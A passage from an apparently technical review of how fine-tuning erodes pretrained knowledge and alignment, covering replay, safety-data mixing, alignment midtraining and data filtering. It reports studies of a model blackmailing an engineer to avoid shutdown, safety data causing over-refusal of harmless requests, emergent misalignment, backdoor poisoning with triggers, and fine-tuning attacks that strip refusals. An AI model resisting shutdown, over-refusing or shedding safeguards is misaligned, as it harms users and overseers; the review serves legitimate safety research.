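$L_0$ and $L$ are the pretraining loss before and after fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens available, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. Bethune and colleagues fitted the five constants separately for each kind of text. $A$ sets the overall amount of forgetting, $\beta$ sets how fast forgetting grows with the fine-tuning data, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks with model size. $B$ measures how much replay helps, and $E$ is a small increase in loss that remains however much pretraining data the mixture contains.

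Replay divides the middle term by $(1 + Bp)^{\alpha}$. For arXiv papers, $B$ is 544 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so a replay share $p$ of 1 per cent divides the term by $6.44^{0.74}$, or about 4. The last two columns of the table apply the published constants to the smallest model and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, and include $E$.

| Fine-tuning text | $B$ | $\alpha$ | Reduction in the forgetting term at 1% | Rise in loss without replay, nats | Rise with 1% replay, nats |
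|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 544 | 0.74 | 4-fold | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| DM Mathematics | 9,135 | 0.74 | 28-fold | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| English Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 2-fold | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Replay helps most with DM Mathematics, which is very unlike web text and causes the most forgetting. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining data, so it causes less forgetting for replay to prevent.

Larger models forget less even without replay. When the 1.27-billion-parameter model is fine-tuned on arXiv papers, the formula gives a rise in pretraining loss of about 0.11 nats without replay and 0.07 with it, and $E$ accounts for 0.06 of each. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate. Pretraining ends at a very low rate, and training further at a higher one undoes some of the benefit of that low rate, even if the model is trained on pretraining text.

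The formula's average error was 0.49 per cent of the total loss. With constants fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it still predicted the pretraining loss of the larger models on larger datasets with an average error of 0.83 per cent.

The loss on the fine-tuning text barely changed with $p$, and a little replay sometimes lowered it. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports a larger benefit in models with 150 million parameters and only 4 million tokens of data for the new task. With the right amount of replay, these models learned as much as they would have from up to 1.87 times as much data without replay.

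### Why such a small share can do so much

In the formula, $1 + Bp$ multiplies the number of parameters, so replay has the same effect as adding parameters. With 1 per cent replay, a 41-million-parameter model fine-tuned on arXiv papers forgets as little as a 264-million-parameter model would without replay. Bethune and colleagues suggest that a share $p$ of the parameters serves the pretraining task, and that these parameters are $B$ times as efficient because the model's features already suit that task.

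This is an interpretation of a fitted curve, as the experiment did not measure which parameters served which task. It also doesn't explain why $B$ is 32 times as large for DM Mathematics as for Wikipedia, when the pretrained models and the pretraining text were the same throughout. If $B$ mainly measured how well the models' features suited pretraining, it should vary much less.

Replay also can't increase a model's capacity. If 1 per cent of old text prevents most of the forgetting and the model still learns the new task equally well, the model had enough capacity for both. Most of the forgetting without replay was therefore avoidable damage rather than new knowledge displacing old.

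The inequality above offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a change in the weights saves 0.001 bits on each new token but adds 1 bit to each token of web text. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the change because its objective doesn't include web text. With 1 per cent replay, the change saves about 0.001 bits per token of the mixture but adds 0.01, so it makes the objective worse.

Replay can work without reteaching the old material. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs, the model had replayed only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text when it reached its best result on the new task, less than one eight-thousandth of the text it had been pretrained on. Such a small sample could not contain everything the model knew, but a change that worsens the model's predictions on web text in general will also worsen them on almost any sample of it. The sample has to be varied, though. When the researchers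 limited the supply of pretraining text so that long runs repeated it many times, the model overfitted to those passages and forgot more of the rest.

A random sample of web text is much less likely to reveal damage to a rare behaviour. Few web pages show an assistant declining a dangerous request, so losing that behaviour adds almost nothing to the code length of the replayed text. In the inequality, $s$ is therefore close to zero, so even a large share of general text would give refusals little protection.

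### Replay without the original data

Many developers cannot replay the original pretraining data because its owner has not released it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) generated a substitute by sampling text from a frozen copy of the model. This text should resemble the pretraining data because pretraining teaches a model to imitate its data.

They either trained on this text like any other text or penalised the KL divergence between the frozen copy's next-token probabilities and those of the model in training. This penalty is the number of extra bits needed to encode the old model's text with the changed model, which is close to He and Lin's definition of forgetting. On self-generated text both methods push the weights in the same direction on average, but the penalty is less noisy because it compares all the possible next tokens instead of only the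 one that was sampled.

In a small test, a 2-million-parameter model learned four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another. Without replay, it lost each task as it learned the next, but with self-generated replay it kept all four. Marek and colleagues then pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty prevented nearly all the forgetting on either real or self-generated text. A low-rank adapter without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, so limiting the size of an update doesn't necessarily limit forgetting.

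They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To obtain replay text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced text like its pretraining data despite its later training as an assistant. On this text, the KL penalty kept the model's scores on three tests of science and general knowledge almost unchanged, and it worked equally well on text from Olmo 3's training data. But ordinary next-token training on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a new distribution instead of keeping its old one.

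None of the three tests measured refusals, and text that resembles web pages would contain few. To protect aligned behaviour by this method, a developer would need to sample replies to requests that call for that behaviour.

### When the model is full

The two-part code predicts that a model with no spare capacity must lose old regularities to learn new ones, even if the old data remain in the objective. Marek and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuning them on Spanish, with the KL penalty applied to self-generated English text. One model was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens.

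The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model could not. With a strong penalty, it kept its English but failed to reach the target loss in Spanish, and with a weak one it reached the target but lost much of its English. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model of this size can store at most 3 megabytes.

This result alone does not prove that the model was full, because long pretraining might make weights harder to adjust. The researchers also trained small models from the start on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving, and none achieved a low loss in both languages. Both languages were present throughout, so the order of training cannot explain the limit, which makes the capacity explanation more convincing.

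Away from this limit, replay reduced forgetting much more than larger model size did. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less when they learned mathematics, but replay removed most of the forgetting at every size.

Large open models are probably less full than the heavily trained one. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 840 tokens per parameter, although Marek and colleagues note that some small models have been trained on up to 60,000. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a model's free capacity also depends on how much of its training data it can usefully store. The experiments measured capacity indirectly, through model size and loss. Apart from the Verilog and 205-million-parameter runs, they mostly used models of up to 46 million parameters. They support the capacity prediction in tiny models but don't show how close a commercial model is to its limit.

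### Overtrained models are easier to damage

Lack of capacity could also explain why OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune with more pretraining in experiments by Springer and colleagues. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The larger OLMo model that didn't show this effect was pretrained on far fewer tokens per parameter.

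However, their theory produces the same effect even when the network has spare capacity. They analyse a simple linear network that learns features of its data in order of strength, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma^2$. Adding random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ to the weights then raises the loss by at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ for each learned feature, where $d$ is the width of the network. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.1. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25, and the noise adds back at least 0.05. For a feature of strength 0.05, learning lowers the loss by only 0.0025, and the noise adds at least 0.005. Longer pretraining keeps adding weaker features, which improve the original network but make the noisy one worse.

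Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether pretraining could make weights less sensitive. When fine-tuning moves the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. The same movement does less damage where the loss is flat, meaning that it curves little. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions by computing each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

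Watts and colleagues pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimiser, then fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.5 in the AdamW models and 0.1 in the SAM models. The SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, so having learned less and kept more room does not fully explain the difference. In a 1-billion-parameter model, using SAM only for the last 50 billion tokens of training reduced forgetting by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40 per cent after rounding its weights to 4 bits.

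Difficulty with fine-tuning is therefore not good evidence that a model has no spare capacity. SAM protected only what the models learned in pretraining, and it might not protect a behaviour that post-training adds.

### Learning rate

The learning rate affects how much a model forgets even when the data stay the same. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small models to a fixed loss on Spanish and found that lower rates preserved more English. But each halving of the rate roughly doubled the number of steps, and the benefit eventually disappeared. Replay let the models learn quickly at a high rate without the usual forgetting.

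The learning rate during pretraining has the opposite effect. Marek and colleagues and Watts and colleagues both found that models pretrained at a higher rate forgot less afterwards. Shortening the period at the end of pretraining when the rate falls also reduced forgetting, even though it made the base model slightly worse.

### Adding safety examples to later fine-tuning

The studies of pretraining replay measure how well models keep general knowledge. To protect alignment in the same way, developers add examples of aligned behaviour to later training. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), an early test of the idea, reports that a small set of safety examples greatly improved models trained to follow instructions, but that too many could make them overcautious.

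Hsiung and colleagues tried this with the models they had aligned themselves, adding safety examples equal to 3 per cent of the harmless datasets and 10 per cent of the 100-example sets. The table shows harmfulness scores for the model aligned with about 7,700 safety examples, which had scored 3.3 per cent before the later fine-tuning.

| Later fine-tuning data | Safety examples added | Score without them | Score with them |
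|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 chat summaries | 3% | 29.7% | 2.7% |
| 52,000 Alpaca instructions | 3% | 32.3% | 21.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 10% | 64.0% | 44.3% |
| 100 very similar Alpaca examples | 10% | 69.7% | 60.7% |

A 3 per cent share of safety examples fully protected the model while it learned to summarise chats, without lowering the quality of its summaries. The same share prevented only about a third of the damage from Alpaca, where every request gets an answer, and lowered the model's conversation score from 5.96 to 5.66 out of 10. A 10 per cent share did less against the 100 harmful examples, which directly contradict the safety examples. The inequality predicts this order, although ten safety examples may be too few to cover the different kinds of harm. Even a share of one half did not fully protect GPT-3.5 in the experiment by Qi and colleagues.

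Developers who lack the original alignment data can generate a substitute here too. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had four chat models write safety-related requests and answer them, then filtered the requests and replaced unsafe answers with safe ones. These examples made up 10 per cent of the data as each model learned five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers afterwards.

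| Model | No safety data | 10% self-generated safety data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 13.68% |

OLMo 2 is the only one of these models with public alignment data, and replaying it gave 0.60 per cent, about the same as replaying the substitute. Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral lost 9 points on a pronoun-resolution test and 4 on medical questions.

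More safety data did not always help. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of safety data from 10 to 30 per cent while training Llama 3 on school mathematics, the model's unsafe answers on one test rose from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent. They suggest that the extra data blurred the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. Another possibility is that the larger set of safety examples contained a smaller proportion of requests that the model had originally answered unsafely. Fang and colleagues tried to draw half of the examples from such requests, but these were scarce.

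*DataRx* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different dataset. A few examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced harmful answers after training on school mathematics, but adding more sometimes increased them. Safety got worse as the share of BeaverTails examples grew. BeaverTails also made three of the four models in Fang and colleagues' study less safe, raising Llama 3's unsafe answers to 31.6 per cent. The share of safety data is therefore a poor guide to a model's safety unless someone has checked what models learn from the examples.

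### Preserving safety or teaching it again

A model that is safer after replay may have learned new behaviour rather than kept its old behaviour. For Llama 3, the raw self-generated data lowered unsafe answers only from 6.28 to 5.91 per cent. Removing the unsafe answers from the data lowered the figure to 4.99 per cent, and replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.58 per cent. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from corrections that the original model did not supply. On one test, 10.5 per cent of the model's answers were unsafe before fine-tuning and under 1 per cent were unsafe after fine-tuning with the corrected data, so the data did more than preserve the original behaviour.

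Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two effects. They taught Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write code, summarise German news and answer science questions, one task after another. For every 5,000 task examples, they added the same 500 safety examples, or 9 per cent of the mixture. Of these, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that could be mistaken for harmful ones. One method trained the model on supplied answers to these requests, while the other, distillation, trained it to match the original model's logits, the scores from which a model computes its token probabilities.

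| Method, Mistral-7B | Change in harmful compliance | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training on supplied answers | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Matching the original model | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Compared with the original model, Mistral trained on the supplied answers complied with far fewer harmful requests but also refused many more harmless ones. Distillation kept both rates close to the original model's. Task scores stayed similar when the researchers combined the methods. This is better evidence that a share of about 9 per cent can preserve existing alignment during harmless training, because distillation mostly keeps what the model already does.

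Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also removed the refusal direction from the models' internal states. After training on the supplied answers, Llama still refused most harmful requests with that direction removed, so this short way of disabling refusals no longer worked. Another short way may exist, so the result does not show that disabling refusals requires a long description.

### Which examples give protection

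According to the inequality, a replayed example helps only if it would take more bits to encode once the behaviour was gone, so adding examples of some other safe behaviour achieves nothing, however many there are. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a case of this kind, in which four models were trained on examples that were acceptable in a research setting but carried the behaviour over to a setting where it violated privacy. General safety data did not reliably prevent this, even when safety examples outnumbered training examples four to one.

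One solution is to choose examples by their effect on code length. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes preventing emergent misalignment by mixing in answers to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned model does. These examples have the largest $s$. But models trained on them gave more incoherent answers to general questions.

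The kind of example can also matter more than its share of the training data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared ordinary harmless instructions, at shares of 1 to 33 per cent, with examples of a model reporting on itself. The self-reports worked better in GPT-4.1 on the dataset tested. At a share of one third, either kind adds one example for every two in the original data, which is no longer a tiny addition.

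The wording of safe answers affects how long they last. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained base models on either a fixed refusal or natural replies that explained what was wrong with each request. Mistral-7B trained on the fixed refusal gave harmful answers to 23.9 per cent of test requests before further harmless fine-tuning and 86.5 per cent afterwards. With natural replies, the figures were 10.5 and 70.1 per cent. Natural replies helped, but they did not make safety durable by themselves. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' evidence that varied safe answers last longer than a single stock phrase.

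### Who controls the training

Replay works only while whoever trains the model includes it. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) considers a service where customers upload data and the provider does the fine-tuning. The provider can add safety examples to every run, even if a customer has hidden harmful examples in the upload.

Alssum and colleagues compared several methods for limiting forgetting in this setting, on three tasks and three families of models. Dark Experience Replay, a form of distillation that matches the aligned model's stored logits on safety prompts, worked best. Elastic weight consolidation, which did less well, keeps no old examples and instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. This penalty roughly approximates carrying a Bayesian posterior forward, which Kessler and colleagues found difficult even in a tiny network.

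Someone who downloads a model's weights can train without any of these protections. With no replayed examples, $r$ is zero and the condition for removing the behaviour is again $mc > R$. Replay makes the behaviour harder to remove only during the training run that uses it. To resist an attacker who controls the training, the finished model itself would need a high reversal cost.

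## Alignment data placed in pretraining

If aligned behaviour is fragile because post-training is so small, one remedy is to teach it during pretraining or midtraining, which can include far more data. Models trained this way have kept their better behaviour through billions of tokens of ordinary post-training. But training that contradicted the behaviour reversed it quickly, in one case with 164 examples. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data has given longer-lasting protection, because an attacker must then teach the model that knowledge from scratch.

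### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems influences how a model behaves. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model was trained on these data unchanged, and another on a version with most of the text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the unchanged data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, or 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

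Each model then answered 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered an aligned action and a misaligned one that brought some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. On the 2,671 questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents, the model with unchanged data chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. The rate was 31 per cent with AI text removed, 51 per cent with the misaligned documents and 9 per cent with the aligned ones. On the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the aligned documents lowered the rate from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had not just memorised answers.

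All four models then received the same post-training, about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Tice and colleagues tested them with a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). The model trained on unchanged data now chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained with aligned documents chose it 9 per cent of the time. The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the model saw them.

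The post-training was a weak test of durability. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. For the behaviour tested, the post-training was therefore closer to neutral data than to contrary data, so we would expect that behaviour to survive. A model can also get a low score without such documents. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model, chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time with the same prompt.

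### Volume and timing

Training used 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, so the ratio $k$ from the elasticity theorem is about 140, close to the 130 for Olmo 3. About 7 per cent of the fine-tuning conversations concerned safety. If these were of average length, they made up 0.05 per cent of all training tokens, and the aligned documents raised the data weight of aligned behaviour to about 1 per cent. If durability grows with data weight, the documents should have helped, and they did.

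However, data weight does not explain the results Tice and colleagues got when they added the documents at different times. In the table, "final stage" means training on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of them from synthetic documents. The percentages show how often the model made a misaligned choice on the questions with matching documents.

| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, HHH prompt |
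|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, final stage only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

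The documents had the largest effect on the base model when they came last, as we would expect from a sequential learner. With the HHH prompt, half a billion tokens in the final stage worked as well as eleven times as many spread over all of training. Adding the documents only in midtraining gave about four fifths of the full benefit with that prompt, but about half without a system prompt.

Early exposure may still make the behaviour more durable. Without a system prompt, misaligned choices rose by 4 percentage points during post-training when aligned documents had been present throughout, and by 14 to 18 points when they had come late. These differences are approximate, because the base models answered differently worded prompts and each condition had only one training run. The model that saw aligned documents throughout also saw more of them. Spreading half a billion tokens of these documents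 evenly over the whole of training would separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

The misaligned documents fit a volume rule even less well. The model that saw them throughout training ended up better than the model that saw none, at 21 per cent against 34 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train away from it. In two-part code terms, the documents may have taught the model to distinguish aligned from misaligned actions, so post-training needed fewer bits to specify which to choose. But misaligned documents seen late in training could teach the same distinction, and they left the models worse than the baseline.

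In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partly similar pattern in a larger model. The researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned or misaligned documents, then on reasoning tasks with no safety training. The copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions like those in the original study. On most tests of chat behaviour, however, copies trained on either kind of document scored similarly, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

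OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour from fewer examples in reinforcement learning. If so, the model may retain the concept of misalignment rather than a preference for or against it.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Data weight also matters for poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in the pretraining data to implant a behaviour. Under the two-part code, how much planted data the attacker needs depends on whether the behaviour has a trigger. Suppose the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 2 bits on each planted document. If it is triggered by a phrase that appears only in the planted documents, it adds no bits to the encoding of ordinary documents. Just over 500 planted documents are then enough, whether the corpus contains a million documents or a billion.

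Without a trigger, ordinary data can contradict the planted behaviour. If 1 in 100 ordinary documents does so, at 2 bits each, the attacker needs about 10,500 documents in a corpus of a million and about 10 million in a corpus of a billion. The number needed grows with the corpus, so success depends on the planted documents' share of it. The share also matters if the model has no spare capacity, because the planted behaviour then competes for capacity with more frequent regularities.

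Some evidence favours a fixed number of documents. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Souly and others finding that poisoning attacks need a nearly constant number of samples. This fits the calculation if the planted behaviour has a trigger, but it concerns installing a behaviour, not how long it lasts. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of aligned text would suffice for larger models. Their documents had no trigger, and the web already contains many stories about AI behaving badly, so the calculation suggests that a larger corpus would need more such documents, at least if they are spread evenly through it.

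### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data entered pretraining and kept the kinds of data the same. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and requests paired with refusals. In some versions, a special marker also labelled harmful text. They introduced the safety data at the start of training, after 20 per cent, after 60 per cent, or never. Until the safety data were introduced, they trained the models only on text that a classifier had judged safe.

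With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest both before and after instruction tuning. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After further training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. Starting from the beginning was best only with SafeBeam, a text generation method that discards continuations likely to lead to the marker for harmful content.

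More safety data did not always make a model safer. A model that received safety data only from the 60 per cent mark, for the last 240 billion of its 600 billion tokens, could be safer than one that received it throughout. The experiment does not show that starting later is better in itself, because it also meant a longer period of safe text and fewer rewritten pages. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language and facts before it can learn more than shallow cues for refusing. GSM8K is also a mild test, since it left refusals largely intact in most of the models that Cao and colleagues studied.

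An earlier start made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart in the models' internal states, but it did not produce the safest models under ordinary sampling. This is further evidence that recognising harm and refusing it are separate.

### Midtraining on rules and principles

A developer can train a model on the principles behind the right choices instead of showing it an AI system making those choices in thousands of situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional stories about admirable AI and documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, such training lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

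In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they supported what the model had learned from the documents. The result shows that the two methods work well together, but gives little evidence about how well the behaviour would withstand training on opposing data.

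Kutasov and colleagues also found that the amount of chat data poorly predicted its effect. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of their test scenarios. Training on 85 million tokens of carefully written responses to similar scenarios lowered this to about 1 per cent, as did training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. Without the step in which Claude revised this advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

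Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of data weight in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter's rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining data. After instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer.

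When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent when the fine-tuning was repeated with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The same experiment in the other direction lowered a profit-seeking model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent. The profit motive may have lasted better because it is already common in web text.

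Baines and colleagues give the size of the 164 examples as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. By either count, the midtraining documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens. In models with 12 to 110 billion parameters, changing the mixture of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did. We would expect these results from a sequential learner, and they are very far from what a joint code predicts.

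We can roughly estimate how many bits the reversal takes. Suppose the charter-following model chose the cheapest crew in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. Encoding that choice would take it about 3.3 bits, so learning to make the choice every time would save at most about 540 bits over the 164 examples. If fine-tuning followed the two-part code, the switch would have to take fewer bits than that to describe. Ordinary training does not make this comparison, so the figure is only suggestive. The switch could still plausibly take few bits, because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well and the model only had to change which one it used.

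The model that had switched to profit could still recite the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

The effect also depended on the type of later training. In a Gemma model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

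Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and concentrated on one artificial task. They also note that AI companies may have better methods than those published. Other work they describe has mixed results. One study found that midtraining on a model specification, a document setting out how a model should behave, can shape what the model learns from later alignment training. Another found that midtraining on a constitution helped, but less when the model had to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

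Midtraining can also prepare a model to learn an exception instead of a general change in behavior. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may behave badly in the context this token marks, but behave well elsewhere. After 258 million tokens of ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky advice, with the token in the system prompt.

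Without the token, the resulting model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model with the same system prompts but no special midtraining. On broader tests, the misalignment rates were 17 and 41 per cent, respectively. One explanation, based on the two-part code, is that adding an exception takes fewer bits if the model already has the rule "bad behaviour belongs to this context".

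Prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token, and the benefit did not reliably carry over to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Openly asking for harmful advice in the system prompt during fine-tuning is simpler and worked at least as well without any midtraining.

### Survival under further fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues also tested whether further fine-tuning would return their post-trained models to their earlier behaviour. They used 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, nearly a fifth of the amount used in the original supervised fine-tuning. The rates of misaligned choices stayed close to those measured after post-training, and the researchers saw no sign of elasticity.

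This is useful evidence against a general pull towards pretraining, but the test had limited power. The model with aligned documents had scored about as well before post-training as after it, so a return to its earlier state would barely have changed its score. In the model with unchanged data, a full return would have raised misaligned choices by about 10 points. The models had also seen the multiple-choice questions before, so they had less to learn. The result agrees with the prediction that a behaviour survives neutral data.

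Fine-tuning on contrary data had a very different effect. Tice and colleagues trained the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, using rank-32 adapters. All four models became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and none of the pretraining conditions protected them consistently. The aligned documents had greatly changed the models' default behavior but had not made that change hard to reverse.

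In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues tried to teach a model to check for danger instead of giving it a set of good examples. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and after every hundred words or so they inserted a short verdict on whether the preceding passage was safe. Post-training used the same format, so the model generated verdicts on its own answers as it wrote them and stopped if a verdict was "unsafe".

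To test whether pretraining contributed anything, they compared this model with one that learned the habit only in post-training. Both models kept the habit after harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the second model soon lost it, while the first, which had also been trained on it during pretraining, kept it for longer. This is among the best evidence that teaching a behaviour early can make it more durable, although the first model's training in the habit also used far more text.

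The protection depended on cooperation from whoever ran the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the fine-tuning data, and at test time they started each answer with the marker that opens a verdict. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded with and without these measures.

| Later fine-tuning | With both measures | With neither |
|---|---|---|
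| School mathematics | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful examples | 7% | 79.5% |

An attacker who has the weights can leave out both measures. SafeLM, a model of the same size whose developers filtered and rewrote harmful pretraining text, was no better at resisting fine-tuning on harmful examples. More than 75 per cent of attacks on it succeeded even when the fine-tuning included some of its original post-training data.

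### Absent and suppressed knowledge

All these methods leave the model able to do what the developer wants to prevent. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning how. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 random access codes of 30 bits each and has learned not to reveal them. A 100-bit change that removes this restriction is enough to elicit every code. If the model never saw the codes, an attacker has to teach it all 30,000 bits, because random codes have no shorter description.

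O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. They removed such text with a list of keywords, and in some versions a classifier, before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9 per cent of those in the next stage. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities.

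They then fine-tuned the models on text about the removed topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after pretraining.

At 2.5 bits per token, 300 million tokens are about 750 million bits. By the same estimate, the 50 harmful examples that undid most of Llama-2's refusals are roughly 30,000 bits. The two attacks had different aims, so the figures do not measure how much better filtering is. The larger figure may also overstate the reversal length, because a smaller and better-chosen set of documents might have taught the missing knowledge. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if restoring refused answers takes a short instruction and restoring missing facts requires describing them.

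A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, such as results from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard added after pretraining helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

A model may also infer what the filter removed. Li and colleagues studied this with a 135-million-parameter model and an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They treated text saying that a drug causes heart failure as acceptable, because a patient might need to know about side effects, but treated answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure as harmful. They removed all the harmful examples, but after harmless fine-tuning the model still answered 43 per cent of such requests, because it could reverse what it had learned from the acceptable text. Removing every mention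 of a harmful effect reduced this to nearly zero, but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 per cent.

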